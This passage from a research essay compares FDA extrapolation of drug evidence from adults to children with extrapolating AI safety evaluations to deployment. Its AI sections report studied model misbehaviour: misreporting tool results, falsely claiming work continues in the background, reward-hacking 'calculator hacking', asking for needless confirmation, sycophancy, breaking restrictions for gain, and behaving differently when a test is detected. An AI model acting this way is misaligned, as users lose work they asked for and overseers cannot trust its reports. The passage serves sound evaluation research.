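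Companies must still run a safety study, and the FDA generally wants at least 100 children in it to take the new drug for six months or more.

### Antidepressants

In 1991, an FDA committee found no clear evidence that the antidepressant fluoxetine increased the risk of suicide. Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, recount that three later analyses of adult trials, two of suicides and one of suicide attempts, also found no increase. Anyone who extrapolated from these results would have expected no increase in children either.

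In 2003, trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in young people suggested that the drug might be causing suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. The FDA asked every manufacturer that had tested antidepressants in children and adolescents to search its trials for such events. *Antidepressant Drugs Increase Suicidality in Children* (Slawson, 2006) summarizes the resulting analysis of 24 trials with 4,582 patients. Reviewers who didn't know which patients had taken an antidepressant identified 130 patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. None of the patients in the trials died by suicide.

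About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against about 2% on placebo. The estimated relative risk was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). The trials lasted only 4 to 16 weeks, so they can't show what happens over years of treatment. The FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the labels in early 2005.

The agency then looked at adults again. Stone and colleagues analysed 372 trials with 99,231 participants and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour among adults overall, but the result depended strongly on age. The table shows odds ratios for the 77,207 participants with psychiatric conditions. A ratio above 1 means the event was more common on an antidepressant than on placebo, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

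| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | Suicidal behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) |
| 25–64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 0.87 (0.58–1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) |

Only 8% of participants were under 25, so they had little influence on the overall result. An analyst who used the adult average would have predicted that antidepressants slightly reduce the risk in children. The age trend points to an increase instead. The odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour fell by 2.6% with each year of age. Extending that trend from 0.79 at about age 43 back to age 14 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, which is close to what the children's trials found. This calculation is rough and relies on the trend holding at ages where the adult trials had few or no participants, but it correctly predicts a higher risk.

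The benefits were also less certain in children. *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (2007) combined 27 trials in patients under 19. Among those with depression, the share who improved was 11 percentage points higher on an antidepressant than on placebo. The difference was 37 points for anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder. Among depressed children under 12, only fluoxetine worked better than placebo.

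The same analysis also found that the drugs increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and attempts in young people, but its estimate of the increase was smaller, at 0.7 percentage points. It combined a somewhat different set of trials and used another statistical method. It concluded that the benefits appeared to be much greater than this risk.

The drugs' effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour changed with age, so the criterion of similar response failed, and matching exposure would not have helped. The disease may also differ with age, but that probably doesn't explain the harm. Stone and colleagues found that, among participants under 25, the increase was largest in those with psychiatric conditions other than depression, which suggests that the cause is how young people react to the drugs.

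There was some reason for concern beforehand. Psychiatrists had long suspected that antidepressants might give patients the energy to act on suicidal impulses before their mood improved, and the FDA had received the 1994 warning about extrapolating results for psychiatric drugs. But neither concern implied that the risk would be highest in the young.

The adult trials did contain a warning, but it was hard to see. Most of them were unpublished, and those that companies had published seldom mentioned suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The data came from eight companies, and each held only its own. Even in the children's trials, venlafaxine was the only drug that showed a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour when analysed on its own. The FDA could have combined the adult data earlier and looked at the effect of age. That would have given it good reason to distrust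 the adult average, but not proof of harm, because the confidence interval for suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the under-25s just includes no effect.

Reasoning from adults to children failed here, but the FDA's rules limited the damage. The companies had run trials in young people, which revealed the harm. The agency still approves few antidepressants for young people with depression. Farchione, of its psychiatry division, lists only fluoxetine, from age 8, and escitalopram, from age 12. Even so, the team behind the count Schneider reports found that antidepressants moved from no extrapolation towards full or partial extrapolation between 2015 and 2021.

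### When drug levels don't match

Exposure matching should be the easiest part of an extrapolation to check, because researchers can measure drug levels in a small number of children. *Exposure Matching for Extrapolation of Efficacy in Pediatric Drug Development* (Mulugeta, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 86 trials of 31 products that companies submitted to the FDA between 1998 and 2012. More than half of the products were antiviral drugs.

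Only seven of the trials, the 8% that Burckart reports, had preset limits for an acceptable match. Children's average total exposure ranged from 0.36 to 3.60 times the adult average, and their peak levels ranged from 0.63 to 4.19 times the adult figure. In several cases, FDA reviewers wrote after seeing the data that the difference was unlikely to matter clinically.

A mismatch between children's and adults' drug exposure can also be deliberate. In a trial of the HIV drug tipranavir, the lower of two doses gave children roughly the same exposure as adults. The FDA approved the higher dose because many of the children had a virus that already resisted several similar drugs, and the data on drug level and response supported it.

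Twenty of the 86 trials did not lead to an indication for some or all of the children they covered. In 13, the company hadn't tested efficacy well enough or hadn't shown it. In the other seven, it couldn't establish a dose or had enrolled too few children. When trials did lead to an indication, the FDA approved the dose the company had tested in 48 of 66 cases. It changed most of the others because the children's drug levels didn't match the adults', and it sometimes chose a dose that no child in the trial had taken. Measuring children's drug levels therefore revealed many errors that would have gone unnoticed if companies had relied on predictions from adult data alone.

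No dose adjustment worked for the HIV drug nelfinavir in children under two. Companies ran four studies in children, giving the drug two or three times a day. Drug levels varied widely between patients of all ages, but most of all in newborns and infants, and no dose reliably gave children under two the exposure that had worked in adults. The FDA did not approve nelfinavir for this age group, and it didn't ask for another study because it thought more data were unlikely to identify a dose.

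The virus was the same, and the drug might well have worked in infants at the right level. But exposure matching requires a dose that produces a fairly predictable level, and nobody could find such a dose.

### Extrapolation without a change of age group

The FDA also extrapolates when it approves drugs for adults, usually with less discussion. *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals* (Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) examined 105 new drugs approved between 2015 and 2017, most of them for adults. It compared the patients in each drug's main trials with the patients for whom the FDA approved the drug, and found 23 extrapolations involving 21 drugs. In 14 cases, the approval covered levels of disease severity that the trials had left out or barely included. Six involved a different subtype of the disease, and three involved the other medicines that patients were taking.

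One of the 21 was sacubitril with valsartan, the heart failure drug that researchers later studied in children. Only 0.8% of the patients in its main trial had the most severe class of heart failure, but the approval made no exception for that class. Another was edaravone, for the fatal nerve disease ALS. Its successful trial enrolled only patients diagnosed within the past two years who still had good lung function, and the drug had not shown a clear benefit in sicker patients. The FDA approved it for everyone with ALS, reasoning that the disease is too variable to identify a stage at which the drug stops helping.

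The count leaves out other differences, such as age, and it includes some cases in which the trials did have patients of a certain kind, but few of them. It also doesn't show how many of the extrapolations were wrong. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the danger with an older drug, spironolactone. After a trial showed that it helped people with heart failure, prescriptions increased fivefold, and many went to patients older than those in the trial. Deaths associated with high blood potassium, a known risk of the drug, tripled. The FDA can require companies to study a drug's effects after approval, but companies often finish these studies late or not at all.

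## What would disease, response and exposure correspond to for an AI system?

An AI system has no disease to treat and takes no dose, so a developer needs counterparts for disease, response and exposure before applying the regulators' criteria. The counterparts proposed here are not an official standard, and no regulator has adopted them.

For an AI system, similarity of disease corresponds to situation similarity, which holds when the target setting presents the same kinds of request, pressure and opportunity for harm as the tested setting. Pressure means anything that makes bad behaviour more likely, such as a tight deadline or a user who keeps insisting. Response similarity holds when the system behaves the same way in the same situation in both settings. Exposure similarity holds when the amount and kind of use match, including conversation length, number of steps, tools, permissions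 and scale.

| Criterion | Part of the mix-times-rate formula | Evidence that could support it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation similarity | The list of kinds and their shares (w) | Records from the target setting, sorted into the tested kinds; interviews with future users | A kind of situation that no test included, or very different shares |
| Response similarity | The failure rate in each kind (r) | Similar results for the same kind of case in several settings, and after testers reword or restage it | A failure rate that changes when only the setting does |
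| Exposure similarity | The amount of use in each case, which affects r, and the number of cases | Enforced limits on length, tools and permissions; records of how long people's sessions last | Failures that increase with length or permissions, when real use exceeds the tested range |

### Situation similarity

This criterion is easiest to meet when a new model replaces an old one in the same product, because people who use a chatbot this month will mostly bring similar requests next month. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations relies on this similarity.

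The analogy fails when testers invent a task that has no counterpart in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives competitive benchmarks and custom-made attack scenarios as typical examples. Such a test can show that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but not how often the behaviour will occur in use, because nobody can say what share of use the situation makes up.

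If the tested and target settings contain the same kinds of situation in different proportions, the developer can reweight the results. If the target setting contains new kinds of situation, the developer can limit the claim to the kinds found in both settings, much as regulators extrapolate for one form of heart failure but not for heart failure in general.

Even the shares are hard to determine in open-ended conversation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that a record of past conversations doesn't reveal the process that produces the next message. What a user types depends on the interface, the user's workflow and the model's own replies. A new model that answers with long plans where the old one asked short questions will receive different follow-up requests, so changing the model can by itself change the mix.

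### Response similarity

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a case in which response similarity held. In its tasks, a model could gain by breaking a restriction. Training a model on these tasks made it better at authorised work, but also made it break restrictions for gain more often. A model with safety training broke them for gain less often.

The researchers then restaged the tasks with different names, documents and tool commands, and the safety training still worked. It also worked on 24 new tasks that varied how much the model was allowed to do and how the permission was phrased. When they widened the permissions, the safety-trained model used the extra freedom and did nearly as much real work as the model trained only on the tasks. A model that had only learned to avoid certain actions would probably not have done this.

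But the researchers deliberately kept the meaning of the permissions the same when they changed the names and documents. A developer who moves an agent into a real workplace doesn't know what has stayed the same. The task-trained model's bad behavior also carried over to the restaged tasks. Response similarity means that a system behaves consistently, which is reassuring only if it behaved well in the tested setting.

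Response similarity can fail because of a small change in phrasing. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The sycophancy score differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question. A test made up only of questions would therefore poorly predict sycophancy towards users who mostly make statements.

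An average score can hide how a model's behavior differs between settings. Suppose one model always misbehaves in one setting and never in another, while a second model misbehaves half the time in both. If a test draws equally on the two settings, both models score 50%. Running more cases won't distinguish them unless the tester reports each setting separately.

### Exposure similarity

Developers can control exposure more directly than the other two criteria, much as doctors control a dose. Suppose a company tests an agent on tasks of up to 50 steps, with permission to read files but not to change them. If the product enforces the same limits, task length and file permissions in deployment will match the tests, but the product will be less useful.

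Exposure similarity fails when people use the system for longer, or with more resources, than the testers did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit, which caps how much text an agent may process. Benchmark results obtained under one limit may not hold for a product with a different one. A related problem arises in tests of whether an AI system can copy itself to other computers without help. The rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as insufficient if the testers tried only isolated parts of the job.

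A longer task can have a higher failure rate even when each step is as safe as before. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error over k steps is 1 − 0.999^k, which is about 1% for 10 steps and 18% for 200. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent may notice an early mistake or build on it, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

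Handling more tasks increases the number of failures but not the failure rate. If a harm occurs once in a million tasks, a product that handles ten million should produce about ten cases.

As with drugs, the developer has to choose the right measure of exposure. Two products can have the same average session length even though the longest sessions are far longer in one of them, just as a child can have the same total exposure to a drug as an adult but a higher peak. If harm occurs mostly in the longest sessions, matching the average is little help.

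The route by which harm reaches a system can matter as well as the amount. *Causal Disanalogy I* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996), a critique of animal experiments, notes that laboratory rats almost certainly encounter a suspected toxin by a different route from people. A harmful request can also reach a chatbot by different routes, such as in a single message or spread over fifty.

### Which differences must be absent?

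*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out formal conditions for carrying a result from one population to another, which it calls transportability. In its main example, researchers measure a treatment's effect in each age group in a Los Angeles trial and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The natural method is to reweight the Los Angeles effects by New York's age mix, which is correct only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

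Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, researchers have to learn the effect from the target population alone.

In between, a result carries over if researchers can calculate it from experimental results in the tested population that don't depend on any marked difference, and from facts about the target population that they can observe without an experiment.

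For the coding assistant, a marker on what users ask for is not a problem as long as the company can find out the new mix of requests. A marker on whether a harmful command takes effect is much more serious, and removing human approvals adds one. So a developer who wants to reuse the tested failure rates may allow for differences in how often each kind of situation occurs, but must assume that a situation of a given kind leads to failure in the same way in both settings.

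Researchers can also go wrong by choosing the wrong trait to define the kinds. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but age does, and older people have more skill. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life, they will be younger than people in Los Angeles with the same skill level. The two groups will then tend to respond differently, even though people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If the cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result is the right forecast for New York, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. Researchers can't determine from the skill data whether the cities differ in age or in when people acquire the skill, so they need to know what causes the difference.

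Categories such as "destructive commands" may be stand-ins of this sort. An unchanged model with the same configuration and exactly the same input has the same chance of producing each possible output wherever it runs. If it proposes harmful commands more often in the target setting, its input must differ in some way that the testers' categories missed, perhaps in the earlier conversation or a file it has read. The difference can be as minor as putting a harmful request into the past tense.

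Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Developers do the same when they list limitations at the end of a safety evaluation without also stating which differences they assume to be absent.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, whereas developers keep updating their AI models and the software around them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings about one model version may not hold for another, and that findings from people who know AI tools well may not transfer to people who don't. Medicine has a mild version of this problem. EMA lists a formulation's inactive ingredients, and other treatments that only the target patients take, among the differences that could limit extrapolation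 of safety, but these rarely change every few weeks.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) base their position in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* on this difference. They write a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the surrounding software (including its instructions, memory and tools), and C is the context, meaning the users, tasks and human oversight.

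Their example is two clinical advice systems that use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, so a user who asks about a drug interaction gets an answer at once. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies, and withholds any recommendation until it has those facts. Testing the model alone can't reveal this difference.

They also checked what 16 benchmarks measure. None scored whether a system helps users verify its answers, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how it works. They therefore ask developers to report the model, software and context together, and to state which deployed configurations the evidence supports. In their own experiment, the same added instructions helped one model and not another, which suggests that testing the software separately won't solve the problem either.

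They consider the objection that companies already monitor their products in use, and reply that figures such as clicks and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its output. They also concede that their scoring scheme comes largely from research on how people interact with computers, and that another scheme would have found different gaps.

The paper's argument allows an inference from the model to the deployed system if the software and context are fixed, or if there is reason to think they don't matter, so its position is less sweeping than its title may suggest. A similarity argument has to supply that reason. Reporting the model, software and context is still a minimum requirement, because otherwise nobody can tell what setting was tested.

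Another difference is that physiology gives regulators reasons to expect similarity. They know roughly how a kidney matures and clears a drug, while the causes of a language model's behaviour are poorly understood. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of extrapolating from animals to humans and concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. By that standard, most evidence about AI behaviour is a weak basis for extrapolation.

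The comparison with drugs still has some value. The FDA's decision on seizure drugs rested partly on a pattern across eight drugs with different mechanisms. AI developers could build a comparable record by testing many models in both kinds of setting, even without fully understanding any of them. Familiar biology can also mislead because, as LaFollette and Shanks stress, different species often achieve the same function by different means.

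Diseases also don't react to being studied in the way that AI systems and their users can. A model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and people change their habits once they have a new tool. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a change of this kind a structure-altering intervention. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), retells his example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first everyone gained. Then landowners, needing to harvest quickly, rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and the poorest villagers lost wages. An accurate study of the village before the project could have missed this. Similarly, users may stop checking the work of an AI assistant that makes few mistakes, and its early record would then come from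 a period when they were more careful.

Finally, evidence that a system is aligned is mostly safety evidence, which regulators were slowest to extrapolate. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* adds that a few serious deviations can change the verdict on a system's overall safety. For example, it would be misleading to call an assistant "99.9% safe" if it deletes a customer database in one session out of a thousand.

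Some claims about AI safety are more like the claim that a drug works than others are. For example, evidence from the tested setting can support the claim "This check blocks commands that delete backups" much more easily than "This assistant will do no harm".

### The extrapolator's circle

Even a clearly stated similarity argument needs evidence, and it is hard to see where it could come from. LaFollette and Shanks set three conditions for predicting an effect in humans from an effect in animals. The two must share causal features, those features must be causally connected to the effect, and there must be no causally relevant differences between the two. They argue that researchers can't know that the last condition holds until they have tested humans, at which point they no longer need the animal tests.

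Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle. The company with a year of approved commands faces it too. To learn whether the assistant behaves just as well without approvals, the managers apparently have to run it without approvals, and then they no longer need the old record.

Steel replies that researchers can work out the mechanism in the tested population and then compare only the stages at which the target is likely to differ in a way that matters. He calls this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Scientists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. The toxin also caused a characteristic kind of mutation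 in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The scientists could conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole process in a living person.

Comparing a late stage can save even more work. If every effect of the toxin has to pass through one stage shortly before cancer develops, a match at that stage means any earlier differences haven't blocked the effect.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) argues that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten contaminated food, and some had developed liver cancer. It was unclear whether aflatoxin had contributed, because many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something that nobody has tried in the target population. Free bed nets that reduced malaria in one region may fail in another where people use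 them for fishing. Statistics from the second region can't reveal this if nobody there has received a net. Deciding whether to give an AI system more autonomy than it has had before usually requires this harder kind of prediction.

Steel's method can show that aflatoxin causes cancer in at least some humans, but not how often. A developer who wants to forecast F also needs the failure rates.

The method seems to require a known mechanism. Nobody can trace a language model's decisions from start to finish, but engineers know how the rest of an agent works because they built it. The model receives a request and proposes a command, software checks whether the command is allowed, and if so, the computer runs it. An agent that acts only through commands can't delete a file without issuing one, so all harm of this type requires a command. Engineers can compare the commands the model proposes in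 the two settings without explaining why it proposes them. This doesn't help with harm that comes through words alone, such as bad medical advice.

Matching behaviour is weaker evidence when the reasons for it are unknown. In *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) argues against Steel that different mechanisms can produce the same data. One model may refuse a request because of what complying would lead to, and another because the request resembles those it learned to refuse in training. Both respond the same way until somebody rephrases the request. Testers can reduce the risk of missing this difference by varying the wording, the tools and the order of events, but they can't try every variation.

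Khosrowi suggests gathering evidence about parts of the process. Researchers could check whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes, and ask residents what they would do with a net. Likewise, before letting an assistant act on its own, a company could run its automated check on commands from the target users' ordinary work, and ask those users how often they expect to review what the assistant has done. People's predictions about themselves are unreliable, so Khosrowi expects such answers to support a judgment of similarity but not a numerical estimate.

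He rejects handing out nets in the target region as a solution because that would measure the effect directly and make the earlier study redundant. This is true of a trial large enough to measure the effect, but a smaller one can be used to check a single assumption while relying on existing evidence for the rest. Regulators use drug levels from a few children in this way. A company could similarly run 100 unsupervised sessions on copies of its files and compare the proposed commands with those in the old record. If a serious harm occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the pilot has only about a 1% chance of including it. For harms that rare, the company would still depend on the old record and on its argument that the failure rates carry over.

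## How well do tests forecast ordinary use when little else changes?

The easiest extrapolation for an AI developer is from one version of a model to the next in the same product. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, while the users and their requests changed only gradually. If tests can't forecast misbehaviour in these conditions, they are unlikely to forecast it when users, tasks or permissions change as well.

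*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses these releases to check deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations. It compares the method's forecasts with what the models did after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. Researchers randomly sample messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. For each message, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, which no user sees.

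An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. For each known kind, a grader (another model with written instructions) reads the replies and marks those that show it. The share of marked replies is the forecast. The researchers fix the forecast and the grading instructions before release. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the share marked there with the forecast.

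This method takes the mix in the mix-times-rate formula from the old model's users and measures the new model's failure rates directly, so it works even if the new model behaves quite differently from the old one. It needs exposure similarity as well as situation similarity, meaning that the test software must give the model the same tools and conditions as the product. The model also must not behave differently because it recognises a test. This seems a smaller problem here, since GPT-5.2 labelled replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often.

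Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing a tool's output and telling users that work is continuing in the background when it isn't. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

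### Forecasts and outcomes

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. On a log scale, forecasting 2 cases when there are 4 is as large an error as forecasting 200 when there are 400. OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5-fold, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

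The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so anyone who knows roughly which kinds are common will get a high correlation. In the published figures, the simulated rates correlate with the actual ones at about 0.88, but the old rates from GPT-5.2 correlate almost as well, at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

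The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
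| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Simulation's average score was slightly worse, although it scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The score depends on the probability each forecast gave to the number of cases the researchers later counted, so large errors on common misbehaviour count heavily and a few kinds determine the average. Excluding fabricated facts would have put simulation ahead, while excluding misstated tool results would have put it much further behind.

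A forecast of no change can't warn a developer about what will get much worse, which is mainly what the developer wants to know before a release. Simulation was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This split favours simulation, because a forecast of no change does worst on the kinds that changed most. Developers also can't know before release which kinds those will be.

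OpenAI's established test uses hard prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, the actual rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

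Simulation does better than the hard prompts, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which no model had produced in that test, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those cases, simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven of ten. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

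Hard prompts, like invented tasks, are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in use. With GPT-5.1, for example, the rate of unsafe replies to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in actual use the rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000, as simulation had indicated.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between test results and live use. In invented conversations about self-harm, designed to be difficult, 90.1% of the updated model's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the updated model on live users. The difficult conversations may be too unusual to predict much about ordinary use, but the live experiment may also have been too small to reveal a rare problem. OpenAI said it would investigate.

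Williams and colleagues made only their GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or estimates based on hard prompts.

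The April forecasts beat the hard-prompt estimates, with a p-value of 0.006 (the chance of a result at least this favourable if simulation were no better). The researchers then found a mistake that had weakened those estimates. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

Agreement between forecast and outcome is also weak evidence that the graders are right. If a grader overlooks half of all harassment in both the simulation and real use, the two rates will still match.

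### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Instead the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Calculator hacking is a fairly minor deception, but a 21-fold underestimate of a more dangerous behavior could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

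The method was better at detecting calculator hacking than at estimating how often it occurred. When the researchers retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their audit found the behaviour, so it could have warned OpenAI in advance. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in this traffic, so this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind probably occurred in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The estimate assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations.

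### Why the forecasts missed

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues ran it again on the openings of its own conversations. Users had brought these same openings to the live model, so any gap between this replay and real use comes from chance or from differences between the test software and the live software. The researchers then compared this replay with the earlier one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations, to see how much it mattered that users had brought different conversations to the new model.

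Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 20 times in the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations and 30 times in the replay of GPT-5.2's. The software then causes a twofold underestimate, and the older conversations cause a 1.5-fold overestimate. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of 1.33.

Differences between the test software and the live software caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Between these two releases, situation similarity held fairly well, but exposure similarity failed in some cases. It is a little surprising that situation similarity held, because a new model can change what users ask next, and the replay covers only a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns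 didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating the test replies through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting difficulty because what they return depends on things outside the conversation, such as the current content of a website. Models also often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, and a replay in which the tools always work would miss those cases.

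These errors are easier to fix than changes in what people ask, because the developer controls the test software. The developer can also look for them before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known record. This check is a form of bridging evidence, a small amount of data from the target setting or an intermediate one, used to test part of a similarity argument.

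The rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use also changes over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks in which one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the product's standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

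Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", that is, in what a model can access and do. If OpenAI let ChatGPT make payments, for example, hardly any older conversations would contain a request to pay a bill, so replaying them would provide almost no evidence of how often the model pays the wrong person. The finding that changing the conversations has a small effect therefore applies only to new models that can do roughly what the old ones could.

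### Forecasts from public conversations

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside evaluators can't replay them. WildChat is a public alternative, with about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models, and the users agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The mean error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

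The conversations were about two years old or more and came from people willing to make them public. The loss of accuracy is modest given such large differences. That fits the finding that, at least for ordinary chat, changes in what users ask mattered less than the software did.

Forecasts are less accurate for tasks that involve tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with agents as for the other kinds. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

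A likely reason for those misses is that WildChat contains few long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they offered few opportunities to misreport a tool's results or claim to have finished a job. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested other developers' models, having 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appear in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these eleven models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

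This agreement might mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as handling uncertainty badly. Testing how well WildChat forecasts the use of other companies' products would also require those companies' private records. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run this check on their own data.

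### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has published forecasts for later models too, but changes to the method have made them hard to verify. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in April, described the method as experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledged that by July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the April forecasts with real use.

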